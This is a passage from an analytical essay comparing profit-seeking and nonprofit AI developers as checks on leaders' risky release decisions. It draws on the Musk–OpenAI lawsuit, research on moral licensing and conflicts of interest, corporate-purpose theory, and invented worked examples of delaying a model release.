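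On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The legal time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims.

The verdict form shows that the jury answered only questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026), so it did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust or unjustly enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that jurors had no need to decide whether Microsoft had helped with any breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff should count against him. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

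The verdict therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI's leaders were after money or that they were serving the mission. The testimony is better evidence of their motives, but it shows several in each person. Brockman wanted to be rich and to get away from Musk, while Altman gave up the usual founder's stake but wanted to be in charge.

### Founders who control profitable companies

Thompson hoped that shareholders would restrain a leader with grand ambitions, but shareholders can't overrule the leader at two of the largest American companies building AI.

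Zuckerberg has used his majority of the votes at Meta to pursue virtual reality for years, against the wishes of some investors. Meta's annual reports show that Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and virtual worlds, lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023. Zuckerberg may expect this spending to pay off, and he may also want to be the person who built the next great computing platform. The two motives lead to the same spending, so investors can't tell them apart by reading the accounts.

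Musk has even more power at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that he held 85.1 percent of the votes before the company went public. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a version of its share prospectus, he can elect the whole board, and the company will use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules. Fortune (2026) described a letter in which the overseers of several investment funds complained that only holders of a special class of shares can remove Musk as chief executive. Musk controls those shares, so he can't be removed without his consent.

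SpaceX also shows that a profit motive predicts little when the profits may be many years away. It reported a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, then lost almost as much in the first three months of 2026. A company can seek profit while losing money for years, as Amazon did early on. But if shareholders accept a promise of profit in 2040, a founder can justify almost anything today, including a dangerous release that gains customers or a long delay that protects the company's name. Outsiders would then need to know the founder's plans and beliefs in detail, though a profit motive should make that unnecessary.

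Investors may also want more than a return on their shares, as Weiss noted of the technology companies that back AI startups. Thompson's article gives an example. Microsoft had a perpetual licence to OpenAI's technology, up to the point of AGI, and during the crisis of November 2023 it announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. Its wish to make money was clear, but it wanted the money for itself and was prepared to take in much of OpenAI's staff, whereas an ordinary shareholder would be expected to protect OpenAI's value. Thompson thought that Microsoft might in effect acquire the company for nothing.

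### When investors can restrain a founder

Supporters of profit can reply that founders with voting control still need other people's money. Investors who can't vote a founder out can refuse to buy new shares. They can also sell the ones they have, which can lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in stock. Meta's experience in 2022 gives this reply some support. Its share price fell by nearly two-thirds that year, and in October the investor Brad Gerstner asked Zuckerberg in an open letter to cut staff and limit spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. About two weeks later, Meta announced it would lay off 11,000 people.

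Zuckerberg said he had hired too many people during the pandemic, so he might have made the cuts without the letter. Reality Labs lost more money the following year. Investors seem to have gained some influence over the company's general costs, but very little over the project Zuckerberg cared about most.

The need for cash can also push founders to work with their rivals. Axios reports that SpaceX has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, even though Anthropic competes directly with xAI. A founder who cared only about winning the AI race would probably not help a competitor train its models. Musk may have other reasons for the deal, but a company with SpaceX's losses could not easily turn down that much revenue.

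This pressure is strongest when a founder needs money soon and investors are willing to walk away. AI developers need so much money that their investors should have plenty of influence, but investors compete to get into the most promising companies, and many will accept weak rights to get in. Investors still bought SpaceX's shares when it went public in June 2026, a month after the fund overseers published their objections to its voting structure.

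Shareholders can also sue. A jury found that Musk defrauded Twitter's shareholders in 2022 by threatening to abandon his purchase of the company. A federal judge let the verdict stand in July, leaving him facing up to $2.6 billion in damages (Stan, *Judge upholds Musk Twitter investor fraud verdict*, 2026). Musk appealed in November (The News International, *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court*, 2026). Voting control is no defence against such a suit, so even a very powerful founder has to be careful about what he tells the market.

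Rules about honesty towards investors can help other people understand a company too. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter from SOC Investment Group, which complained that SpaceX's filing left out Musk's public statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. The group wanted to know whether xAI had lost value. People worried about safety might want the same information because a developer that has lost many staff may have lost people who test its models.

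But investors mostly restrain ambitions that cost them money. If Musk spent SpaceX's cash on a city on Mars that would never earn anything, shareholders would have good reason to object. If a founder rushes out a dangerous model because he wants to be remembered as the first to build AGI, his investors may be pleased, because being first could also make them rich. They are most likely to put pressure on a founder who wants to hold back a profitable model to protect strangers.

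## Whether a mission makes it easier to excuse oneself

Thompson worried that nothing outside a leader would restrain messianic impulses. The leader's own conscience may not restrain them either, because people who believe they are doing good have less reason to feel guilty about the harm they cause. In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis suggested that it may be better to live under robber barons than under "omnipotent moral busybodies".

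Lewis thought a robber baron may sometimes relent, and may one day have stolen enough. He thought those who torment people for their own good never stop, because they act "with the approval of their own conscience". A greedy man might therefore stop because he is satisfied or because his conscience objects, but the conscience of someone who believes he is helping encourages him to continue. Lewis assumed that the people he was attacking meant well, and he thought this could make them worse than tyrants in some respects.

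Those people were penal reformers who wanted to replace fixed sentences with compulsory treatment lasting until experts declared the criminal cured. An AI developer holds no one captive, but the point about conscience applies to it fairly well. The point about appetite is less convincing. It contradicts the older defence of commerce that Hirschman described, in which writers trusted greed precisely because nothing satisfies it. A company is even less likely than a baron to decide it has enough, since investors who have made their money can sell their shares to others who want to make more.

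Lewis's remedy was to punish people only as much as they deserve, not to put robber barons in charge. Any juror can judge what someone deserves without being an expert. The rule would stop a well-meaning official from jailing an innocent man to deter others, however much good that might do. The nearest equivalent for a developer would be a limit on the risk it imposes on strangers, which it would respect even when it expected that exceeding the limit would do a lot of good.

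### "The world is safer if we lead"

The most tempting excuse at an AI developer starts from the belief that the company is more careful than its rivals. The directors can check each step of the reasoning behind that excuse.

| Step | What the directors could check |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody will soon build very powerful AI, whatever we do. | How far behind the nearest rivals are, and whether our releases make them hurry |
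| We are more careful than those rivals. | How everyone's models do on the same outside tests, and how much revenue each developer has given up for safety |
| So the world is safer if we stay ahead. | What we have done with our lead so far |
| We will lose our lead unless we release this model now. | The size of the lead compared with the length of the delay |
| So the risk of releasing it is justified. | Whether staying ahead prevents more harm than the release is likely to cause |

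The argument can be sound, but several developers can't all be right to use it. If Cowen is right that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each think the world would be best served by their own company winning, at least two of them are mistaken. The third step, that a lead makes the world safer, also holds only if the leader uses the lead for something like extra months of testing. A developer that uses every lead to start on its next model sooner adds little safety by being ahead.

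Beacon, the imaginary nonprofit with a flawed model, shows how much depends on the last two steps. The flaw would take two months to fix, and releasing the model now would cause $400 million of damage on average. If Beacon is six months ahead, it will still be four months ahead after the repair, so it has no need to hurry. If it is two months ahead, the repair would use up its lead, so its directors have to estimate what the lead is worth. Suppose a careless developer in the lead would cause $8 billion more harm on average than Beacon would. Leaving lost sales aside, waiting is more dangerous only if it raises that developer's chance of taking the lead by more than 5 percentage points, because 5 percent of $8 billion is $400 million.

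Directors who skip these checks can use the same argument for every release. At profit-seeking Tally, the excuse that a rival would have released anyway only makes a release seem harmless. Beacon's argument can also lead its directors to see their release as a duty and any delay as irresponsible, so that they want to release out of conscience as well as ambition.

### Altman on people who want to protect the world

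In August 2026, Altman made a charge much like Lewis's. He told the podcaster David Senra that many people are so nervous about the risks of AI that they "feel a need to protect the world" and would trade a lot of liberty for safety. He worried that their fear could leave a few companies or people in control of the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026). Altman named nobody, but SiliconANGLE took him to mean Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has called for more government regulation.

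The charge is reasonable, because someone who feels responsible for saving the world could use that to justify taking a lot of power. But it also applies to Altman, who leads a company with a grand mission and wanted that job as early as 2017. SiliconANGLE also pointed out that OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed. If Altman believes that his rivals would concentrate power and OpenAI would share it, he has his own version of "the world is safer if we lead" and could use it to excuse the same risks.

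Altman could still be right about Amodei. But unlike the experts Lewis feared, whom only fellow experts could criticise, Amodei is asking for regulation, which would give people outside his company some power over it.

### Whether good deeds give people licence

Psychologists have studied a related habit called moral licensing, in which people who have done something good then behave worse, as if they had earned the right to. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) employed more than 1,500 workers and introduced corporate social responsibility, meaning that the employer did some good beyond its business. This increased the number of workers who shirked their main duties by 24 percent.

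The pattern of shirking matched what moral licensing predicts, though the researchers inferred people's reasons from their behaviour. The workers also cheated their employer, whereas a developer's directors would be endangering strangers. The employer was a firm that took up a good cause, so it resembles a for-profit developer with a mission at least as much as it resembles a charity.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating some of the best-known licensing experiments. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated one from 2001 with 932 people online. Participants first chose between five job applicants. For some participants, the outstanding applicant was a woman or a black man, so making the obvious choice also gave them evidence that they weren't prejudiced. They then read about a second job and said whether it suited men better than women, or white people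 better than black people.

In the original study, people with this evidence were more willing to favour men or white people for the second job. Xiao and colleagues found almost no effect on the question about race, at most 0.08 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). On the question about gender, they found the opposite effect, of 0.38 to 0.50 standard deviations.

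Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offer a possible explanation. They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found that licensing was much stronger when people knew someone was watching. The effect was 0.65 standard deviations for people who were observed and 0.13 for those who were not. After the researchers corrected for journals' preference for publishing positive results, the first figure fell to 0.51 and the second to about zero. The larger effect comes from only 546 people, so its true size is uncertain.

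If people used good deeds to excuse themselves in their own minds, they should do so even when nobody is watching. The results fit better with people relying on their reputation, because they expect others to judge them less harshly after a good deed. Rotella and colleagues call the evidence that people excuse themselves privately inconclusive. A developer known for caution might therefore knowingly take more risks because its directors expect the public to forgive it. That would be a problem for outsiders, but it would not show that the directors were fooling themselves.

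The analysis left out studies in which people relied on someone else's good deeds, as List and Momeni's workers may have done. Licensing also differs from the reasoning in "the world is safer if we lead". In most of these experiments, the good deed comes first and the bad one is a separate act, whereas the developer's directors think the risky release is itself the good deed.

### The halo inside charities

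Isabel de Bruin Cardoso, who teaches organisational ethics at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, has studied this second kind of reasoning in nongovernmental organisations (NGOs), which include many charities. She used to advise NGOs on preventing sexual harassment and abuse, and noticed that formal safeguards didn't always work. She suggests in *The NGO Halo effect* that staff can come to glorify their organisation's mission, its morals and one another. She thinks the non-distribution constraint is one cause, because staff find it easier to see their organisation as good when nobody can pocket the surplus.

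She describes three ways this glorification can lead to misconduct. Staff may think the mission justifies bad means (moral justification), put the organisation's values above the law or other people's standards (moral superiority), or assume that good colleagues don't need checking (moral naivety). Some of the people she interviewed called their colleagues "heroes" and "angels".

De Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues (2024), in *How moral goodness drives unethical behaviour in NGOs*, collected 151 cases of misconduct from interviews with 34 staff and volunteers. They linked 92 percent of the cases to the halo: 45 percent to naivety, 25 percent to superiority and 22 percent to justification. People who used the mission as a justification had often given donors false reports or covered up misconduct so that the work could continue.

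"The world is safer if we lead" is a form of moral justification, which accounted for only about 33 of the cases. Naivety accounted for twice as many. At an AI developer, naivety might mean that a team skips an outside review because everyone on it cares about safety. The team wouldn't need an elaborate excuse, because no one on it would think they were taking a risk.

The interviews can't show how often a halo leads to misconduct, because the researchers started with cases of misconduct and looked for a halo behind each one. They didn't count NGOs whose staff glorified the mission and behaved well. They also acknowledge that they can't claim the halo is the only or main cause. De Bruin Cardoso also ran two surveys with 804 participants in total, and in *The Dark Side of the NGO Halo* she describes the halo's effect on unethical behaviour as moderate.

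*How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices* (De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein, 2025) treats the connection between glorifying an NGO and behaving unethically as a reason for NGOs to strengthen their ethics management. That may be sensible advice, but the connection could also run the other way if people who have behaved badly praise the mission to make themselves feel better. The research also looked only at NGOs, so it can't show whether staff at a bank or an oil company glorify their employer just as much.

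### How money bends judgement

People with no mission also deceive themselves when they stand to gain. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a road accident. Half played plaintiffs suing for $100,000, and half played defendants. Before negotiating a settlement, each student guessed how much a real judge who read the same file had awarded, and could earn a reward for accuracy. In 26 pairs who received no further help, the plaintiff's guess averaged $21,783 more than the defendant's.

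The students were playing for points towards their grades, but the researchers had seen similar results when they used money. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. An engineer who holds $3 million of her employer's stock might do the same with test results. When a result is worrying, she could sincerely look for faults in the test and find some, but not look as hard when a result is reassuring.

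Warning people about the bias made no difference. They expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune. But when the researchers asked another 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing, the gap fell to $4,676. Only 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. Directors of both for-profit and nonprofit developers could try the same exercise by writing down the best case against a release before they vote on it.

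Professionals also show this kind of bias. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked 139 auditors at a large accounting firm to judge five sets of questionable accounts. They told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved 29 percent of the accounts on average and the second group 21 percent, though both groups saw the same facts and neither had a real client to please.

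In a second experiment, the researchers tried to separate the effect of money from that of loyalty. They made some participants advisers to the buyer or the seller of a company, then asked each adviser for a private estimate of the company's value, with a reward for matching a panel of experts. The experts valued the company at $14 million, while sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The advisers knew they were somewhat biased but badly underestimated how much.

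Paying the advisers according to how well their client did made no clear difference to their private estimates. Advisers on a fixed fee were biased too, apparently just because they had been on someone's side. Moore and colleagues suggest that bias caused by money may be easier to notice, since people who slant a judgement for cash can admit to themselves that they did so. People with a less obvious motive may change their beliefs to fit what they have done. This is the best experimental support for the idea that people who seek profit are more honest with themselves. But it is only a guess at why the study found no effect of pay. The study also tested only 56 advisers, who stood to gain a few dollars each, so it is very weak evidence about people with stock worth millions.

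Larger financial incentives can affect what people report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied environmental audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India, for two years. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. When the researchers changed the market to reward accurate reports, the auditors became more truthful and the plants polluted less. Some auditors may have known they were lying, so the study is better evidence that money corrupts reports than that it corrupts beliefs. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

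### When staff have both a mission and equity

Brockman and Sutskever admitted in 2017 that money had swayed them, which fits the idea that greed is easier to recognise, though they recognised it only after weeks of negotiating. People who know they have a financial interest can also limit its influence, for example by selling their stock or leaving the vote to colleagues. Setting aside a mission they believe in is much harder. But at a company that pays its staff in stock, there may be few colleagues without a financial interest.

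Many people at today's leading AI developers have both a mission and equity. An engineer who would distrust her own reasoning if only her stock stood to gain may trust it when humanity seems to gain too. Tally's directors can't excuse themselves this way, because they don't claim to want anything except money. If a mission-led nonprofit becomes a for-profit company and keeps its mission, its staff gain a financial reason to misjudge risks and can still use the mission to excuse themselves.

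The evidence shows that a mission and money can both distort people's judgement, but it doesn't show that a mission does so more. None of these researchers gave the same risky decision to one group with a mission and another with a bonus, then compared how dangerous each group privately thought it was. Until someone does, supporters of profit have no good evidence for their third premise, that open profit-seekers are more honest with themselves.

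## Whether profit gives a more definite criterion than benefiting humanity

Directors have less room to deceive themselves if they must follow a rule that settles the decision. A loan officer who may lend only to people above a certain income doesn't need much self-knowledge to turn down a friend who earns less. The fourth premise of the case for profit is that profit comes closer to such a rule than benefit to humanity does. The main arguments for this premise come from an older dispute among economists and lawyers over whether managers of ordinary companies should serve anyone besides shareholders.

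### The case for a single objective

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), a magazine essay, the economist Milton Friedman attacked the idea that executives have a "social responsibility" beyond making money for the owners. He argued, among other things, that they wouldn't know how to carry it out. For example, an executive might hold down the price of his product to help fight inflation. That might work, but it might also leave customers with more to spend elsewhere, or cause shortages because the company makes less. Even if he knew what the effect would be, he would still have to decide how much of other people's money to spend on fighting inflation, and how much of that effort his company was responsible for.

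A developer's directors face similar problems when deciding whether to delay a model for humanity's sake. The delay may protect people, or a rival may release something worse in the meantime, and nobody has told the directors how many billions to give up. Friedman added that being chosen as an executive doesn't make someone an expert on inflation. That objection is weaker against AI developers, who know more than most people about how their models could do harm.

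Friedman thought that a manager who simply serves his employers has a "straightforward" criterion, even if it is hard to judge how well he meets it. This is weaker support for profit than it may seem, because he was also describing managers whose employers had set up a hospital or a school for charitable reasons. He was contrasting managers who have a defined job, such as running a hospital, with managers who are supposed to serve society in general. Benefiting humanity is much closer to the general responsibility he attacked.

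Friedman's own criterion also includes a moral judgement. He wanted executives to make as much money as possible while following society's basic rules, including its "ethical custom". That requirement is easy to apply to fraud, which almost everyone condemns. But people have hardly begun to agree on how much risk an AI developer may impose on strangers, so directors who followed Friedman strictly would have to decide that themselves before they could maximise profit.

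In *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), the judge Frank Easterbrook and the law professor Daniel Fischel argued that a manager who must serve both shareholders and the community is accountable to neither, because he can answer a complaint from either by pointing to the needs of the other. An AI developer's chief executive could defend an early release to safety campaigners by saying that the company needs revenue to pursue its mission, and defend a delay to investors by saying that the mission requires it.

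Directors of public benefit corporations must balance several interests, which is a serious problem. Tyler (2012) describes the same apparent conflict in the L3C, a type of American company that pursues charitable aims and can also pay out profits. A traditional nonprofit serves only its mission, so it doesn't have this problem.

A company that serves several interests can also rank them. Rock (2023), in *Easterbrook and Fischel on Corporate Purpose*, describes a model law for benefit corporations that lets a company state in its articles that certain interests come first. OpenAI has such a ranking, since the directors of its business must consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. But they still have to work out what the mission requires.

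In a passage that Rock quotes, Easterbrook and Fischel ask what the goal of a corporation should be and answer, "Who cares?" They argue that if the founders of a newspaper company decide to put the newspaper first and profit second, nobody should be allowed to object, because the early investors agreed to it and later ones paid a price that took it into account. They oppose surprising investors, as when a company promises to seek profit and then suddenly announces that it no longer will. Their argument gives no reason to prefer profit to a mission that the founders declared at the start.

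The economist Michael Jensen made a more rigorous case for a single objective in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, first published in 2001. Suppose a manager must maximise both profit and market share. Cutting prices may increase both for a while, but eventually each new customer costs more than they bring in, and gaining more share means giving up some profit. Unless the manager knows how much profit a point of market share is worth, she has no reasoned way to choose. Jensen concluded that having several objectives amounts to having none. He proposed that managers look after customers, staff and neighbours, but use the long-run value of the firm to decide how much each of them gets.

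Jensen's logic shows that a manager needs a common scale, but the scale doesn't have to be money for shareholders. A malaria charity has one if it tries to prevent as many deaths as it can with its budget. A nonprofit developer could also combine several aims into one by deciding in advance how much delay it would accept to prevent one death. Jensen chose the firm's value for a separate reason, which is that economists expect companies that maximise it to make society richer too. They expect this only if prices cover all the costs, which they don't when strangers bear the harm.

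A more practical advantage of profit is that people who seek it quickly find out how they are doing. *Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay from Manifund, a platform that raises money for charitable projects, points out that a company can learn from its revenue within days or even seconds. A nonprofit that lives on donations may wait three to twelve months between fundraising rounds, and its donors have to guess what will help people in the future. The essay therefore calls making money a "useful proxy" for doing good, but warns that companies can also make money by selling addictive products or harming people who aren't their customers.

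Fast feedback is most useful for decisions that a company makes often and whose results appear soon. A developer can learn in a week whether customers like a new feature. But if releasing a model carries a 3 percent chance of disaster, the release will probably pass without incident, and good sales will then seem to confirm that the directors chose well.

### How much "benefit humanity" leaves open

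Open Magazine's columnist, who saw no doublethink in the pursuit of profit, wrote that a mission in the marketplace inevitably becomes corrupt because people can interpret or twist it. OpenAI's statements show how easily directors could do this without saying anything false. On one of its web pages, OpenAI calls a future with broadly distributed power "safer", which is a reason to give powerful models to many people soon. It also says there that powerful systems must remain safe and subject to human control, which is a reason to hold them back. Both beliefs are sensible, but directors who could choose between them each time could defend almost any release date.

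The wording of a mission can also change. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, compared the US tax forms that OpenAI's nonprofit files. As he explains in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, the form for 2022 gave OpenAI's mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, which OpenAI filed in late 2025, omits "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and gives only the current mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

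The change is weaker evidence than Ebrahim suggests. He takes it as a clear signal that OpenAI now puts profit above the safety of its products, but the wording wasn't really new. OpenAI's charter had already said in 2018 that AGI should benefit everyone, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). OpenAI had therefore used two versions of its mission for years, one with "safely" and one without, and the newer tax form matches the charter. Ebrahim also acknowledges that OpenAI still mentions safety on its website when discussing its mission.

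The deleted word "safely" would not have settled many decisions, since directors would still have had to decide how safe was safe enough. Deleting "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" may matter more. A board with that phrase in its mission can't easily argue that it had to release a model to pay for its computers. Without the phrase, directors can treat revenue as necessary to the mission, and then almost anything that earns money can count as serving humanity.

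OpenAI's leaders have also restated its aims elsewhere. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman moved quickly from the good that AI could do to who will hold power in the future. heise online found the document more political than the charter and more concerned with the present. A company may have good reasons to revise its principles as the technology develops, but if its directors must pursue the mission, outsiders need to know which statement of the mission counts.

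OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published with Altman and Brockman on November 30, 2026, starts from the belief that AI should give people as much power as possible and leave them in control of the future. The essay presents this belief as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes compared with people. It looks at AI through three overlapping "lenses": commercial, national and human. Through the commercial lens, competition brings progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Through the national lens, countries need the most capable systems for their security. A director could take both as reasons to hurry, and the wish to keep people in control as a reason to wait. Jensen would want to know which consideration takes priority when they conflict.

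The essay's proposals are more specific. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI developers to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes their call for "evolving limits" and "sufficient safeguards", which he calls a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

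Downes is right that words like "evolving" and "sufficient" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. But he also mentions that the essay refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. If developers agreed not to train any model below a certain perplexity until it had passed a fixed list of tests, they would have a definite criterion that came from a mission rather than from profit.

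### A three-month delay

Suppose Tally, the imaginary profit-seeking company, and Beacon, the imaginary nonprofit, are each about to release a much more powerful model, and their engineers ask for three more months of testing. All the figures below are invented.

The delay would cost Tally $2 billion and reduce the chance of a disaster that costs the company $50 billion. If *d* is the reduction in that chance, the delay raises expected profit when *d* × $50 billion is more than $2 billion, which means *d* must be more than 4 percentage points.

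Beacon's directors count everyone's gains and losses. The delay would cost the world $20 billion in benefits and reduce the chance of $500 billion in harm by the same *d*. They should wait if *d* is more than 20/500, which is again 4 percentage points.

| | Tally | Beacon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the delay | $2 billion, from orders, contracts and past sales | $20 billion, from estimates of what the model is worth to patients, students and other users |
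| Cost of a disaster | $50 billion, from likely legal claims, lost customers and the company's market value | $500 billion, from estimates of deaths, injuries and damage, with a money value for each |
| *d* | The engineers' judgement | The engineers' judgement |

The two thresholds are equal because Tally bears a tenth of the cost of waiting and a tenth of the harm. If it bore a smaller share of the harm, *d* would have to be larger for waiting to be profitable.

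Tally's directors can base two of their three numbers on market prices, which is a real advantage. But they can't get *d* from a market, and the decision depends on it. Suppose one group of engineers thinks the extra testing would cut the chance of disaster from 7 percent to 2 percent, so *d* is 5 points. The delay is then worth $2.5 billion to Tally and $25 billion to the world, and both boards should wait. Another group thinks the testing would cut the chance from 4 percent to 1 percent, so *d* is 3 points. The delay is then worth $1.5 billion to Tally and $15 billion to the world, and both boards should release. Wanting profit doesn't help the directors decide which group to believe. If they are impatient, they can choose the lower estimate of *d* and still feel that they are basing their decision on the calculation.

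Market prices make more of a difference when the engineers roughly agree. Suppose Tally's directors are also unsure of their figures, but agree that the delay would cost between $1.8 billion and $2.2 billion, and a disaster between $40 billion and $60 billion. Their threshold is between 3 and 5.5 points. Beacon's directors disagree much more, because they have to put a value on lives and on treatments that arrive late. They estimate the cost to the world at $10 billion to $40 billion for the delay and $250 billion to $1 trillion for a disaster, so their threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. If every engineer puts *d* at 8 points, Tally's directors will all vote to wait, while Beacon's may still disagree. But if the engineers can say only that *d* is between 1 and 10 points, neither board can tell whether *d* is above its threshold.

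Profit is therefore the more definite criterion for familiar risks. If a certain kind of flaw has crashed customers' software many times before, engineers can use that record to estimate *d* fairly well. They have no such record for a dangerous ability that no earlier model had. Beacon could also reduce its disadvantage by adopting and publishing one of the monetary values that government agencies routinely put on saving a life when they assess new regulations, so that its board would not have to argue over that value.

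### How far long-run value stretches

Jensen's single objective is the long-run value of the firm, and directors have some freedom to decide what serves it. Friedman saw this in 1970. He thought a large employer in a small town might profit by paying for local amenities, which could attract better staff and reduce theft. He regarded such spending as self-interest, even when executives called it social responsibility. But an executive who just wanted to help the town could justify it to shareholders with the same business reasons.

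A court case about Craigslist, the classified advertising website, shows how much can depend on the way directors explain a decision. Rock describes how the site's founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, restricted eBay's ability to sell its 28.4 percent stake to anyone else. They said they wanted to protect Craigslist's culture of public service from eBay, which might one day buy shares from their heirs. A Delaware judge blocked the plan in 2010 because they admitted that they weren't trying to maximise the company's economic value. Rock notes that they could have defended the plan as necessary for Craigslist's long-term financial success, since eBay was trying to compete with it. Courts usually defer to directors who give such an explanation, so the two men might have won if they had given it.

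Tally's directors could defend either choice as maximising long-run value. Suppose they agree that *d* is 5 points. Those who want to release say that customers who join now will stay for years, so the delay would cost $4 billion. Their threshold is 4/50, or 8 points, so they vote to release. Those who want to wait keep the cost of delay at $2 billion, but say that a disaster would drive customers away for years and cost $100 billion. Their threshold is 2/100, or 2 points, so they vote to wait.

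Jensen has a good reply. Long-run value is still one quantity, which includes the profits of every future year, with distant years counting for less. Directors who look further ahead when estimating the cost of either the delay or the disaster must therefore do the same for the other. If both groups are right about the customers, the delay costs $4 billion and the disaster costs $100 billion. The threshold is again 4 points, and since *d* is 5, Tally should wait. Directors who change the time horizon to suit themselves are misusing the criterion, and a colleague can catch them by redoing the calculation.

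Jensen could add that Tally's directors now disagree only about facts, such as how long customers will stay. Beacon's directors might agree on every fact and still disagree about how much freedom people should give up for safety. This is a real difference between the two criteria, and it is probably the best argument for the fourth premise.

However, directors often have to decide long before anyone can check the facts. Suppose a disaster would wipe out Tally's entire value. The company expects a profit of $3 billion next year, and its investors want a return of 10 percent a year. If profits will grow by 4 percent a year for ever, the standard formula divides $3 billion by the difference between 10 and 4 percent, giving a value of $50 billion. If they will grow by 7 percent, the company is worth $100 billion. A delay that costs $2 billion is then worthwhile if *d* is above 4 points on the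 first forecast, but above only 2 points on the second. If *d* is 3 points, directors who expect slow growth should release the model and directors who expect fast growth should wait. They can't tell from this year's accounts which forecast is right.

Auditors can check the profit a company has already made, and supporters of profit often cite this as an advantage. But Jensen wanted managers to maximise long-run value, because they could maximise a single year's profit by neglecting everything that pays off later. Auditors can't check long-run value, because most of it depends on events that haven't happened yet. This matters especially for developers that still lose money, such as SpaceX.

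A listed company's share price combines investors' guesses about future profits into a single number. But the price can't reflect a worrying test result that investors haven't seen, so directors can't rely on it to decide whether to release the model. Rock thinks that pressure from large investors who want good financial results does more to keep companies focused on shareholder value than any legal statement of purpose. This pressure may push directors towards a clearer answer, but mostly by drawing their attention to sales figures that investors can see and away from *d*.

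Lipshaw (2020), in *The False Dichotomy of Corporate Governance Platitudes*, argues that sweeping statements on either side of the debate about what a corporation is for overlook how complicated managers' work is. For a safety decision, how directors arrive at *d* may matter more than the purpose in the charter. Both kinds of board could commit to a time horizon and a method of estimating *d* before they knew which choice the figures would support. Beacon's document would be longer than Tally's because Beacon would also have to write down how it values lives and lost benefits, but the pages about *d* could be identical.

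## Who can hold the decision-makers to account

Directors can publish a method for estimating risk and then ignore it unless somebody has the power to stop or penalize them. The fifth premise of the case for profit is that outsiders have more of this power over a for-profit developer than over a nonprofit. A company's shareholders can vote directors out, sue them or sell their own shares, and a nonprofit has no shareholders.

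Comparing accountability under a profit motive and a nonprofit mission means asking who answers to whom, for what, and with what penalty. A restaurant manager, for example, answers to the owner for sales and can lose her job. She also answers to a health inspector for the kitchen, and the inspector can close it. The owner may have much more power over her than the inspector does, but that power makes the food safer only if the owner has a reason to care about hygiene.

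| Who can demand an answer | Who answers, and for what | Possible sanction | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders, by voting | Directors, usually for returns | Losing their seats | Founders hold most of the votes at Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic |
| Shareholders, by suing | Directors, for disloyalty or for failing to oversee the company | Damages or a court order | Courts rarely second-guess business decisions |
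| Shareholders, by selling | Managers, for expected profits | A lower share price and costlier capital | A risky release may raise expected profits |
| Investors and regulators, under disclosure rules | The company, for telling investors the truth | Fines and damages | The rules cover what matters to investors |
| State attorneys general | A nonprofit's directors, for pursuing its purpose | Investigation and court orders | They have many other duties and depend on what the nonprofit tells them |
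| Donors | A nonprofit's leaders, for their use of gifts | No more gifts, and occasionally a lawsuit | A developer with large revenues doesn't need them |
| Mission directors | Executives, for serving the public purpose | Dismissal or a veto | Staff and suppliers can threaten to leave |

### What shareholders enforce

Suppose Tally's shareholders learn that it released the flawed model two months early, with a 2 percent chance of causing $20 billion in damage to strangers. If nothing goes wrong, which is 98 percent likely, the shareholders are pleased. If the disaster happens, courts make Tally pay a tenth of the damage, or $2 billion, and the shareholders may well dismiss the board. But they would be punishing the directors for the company's $2 billion loss, and they have no financial reason to ask about the $18 billion that the strangers lost.

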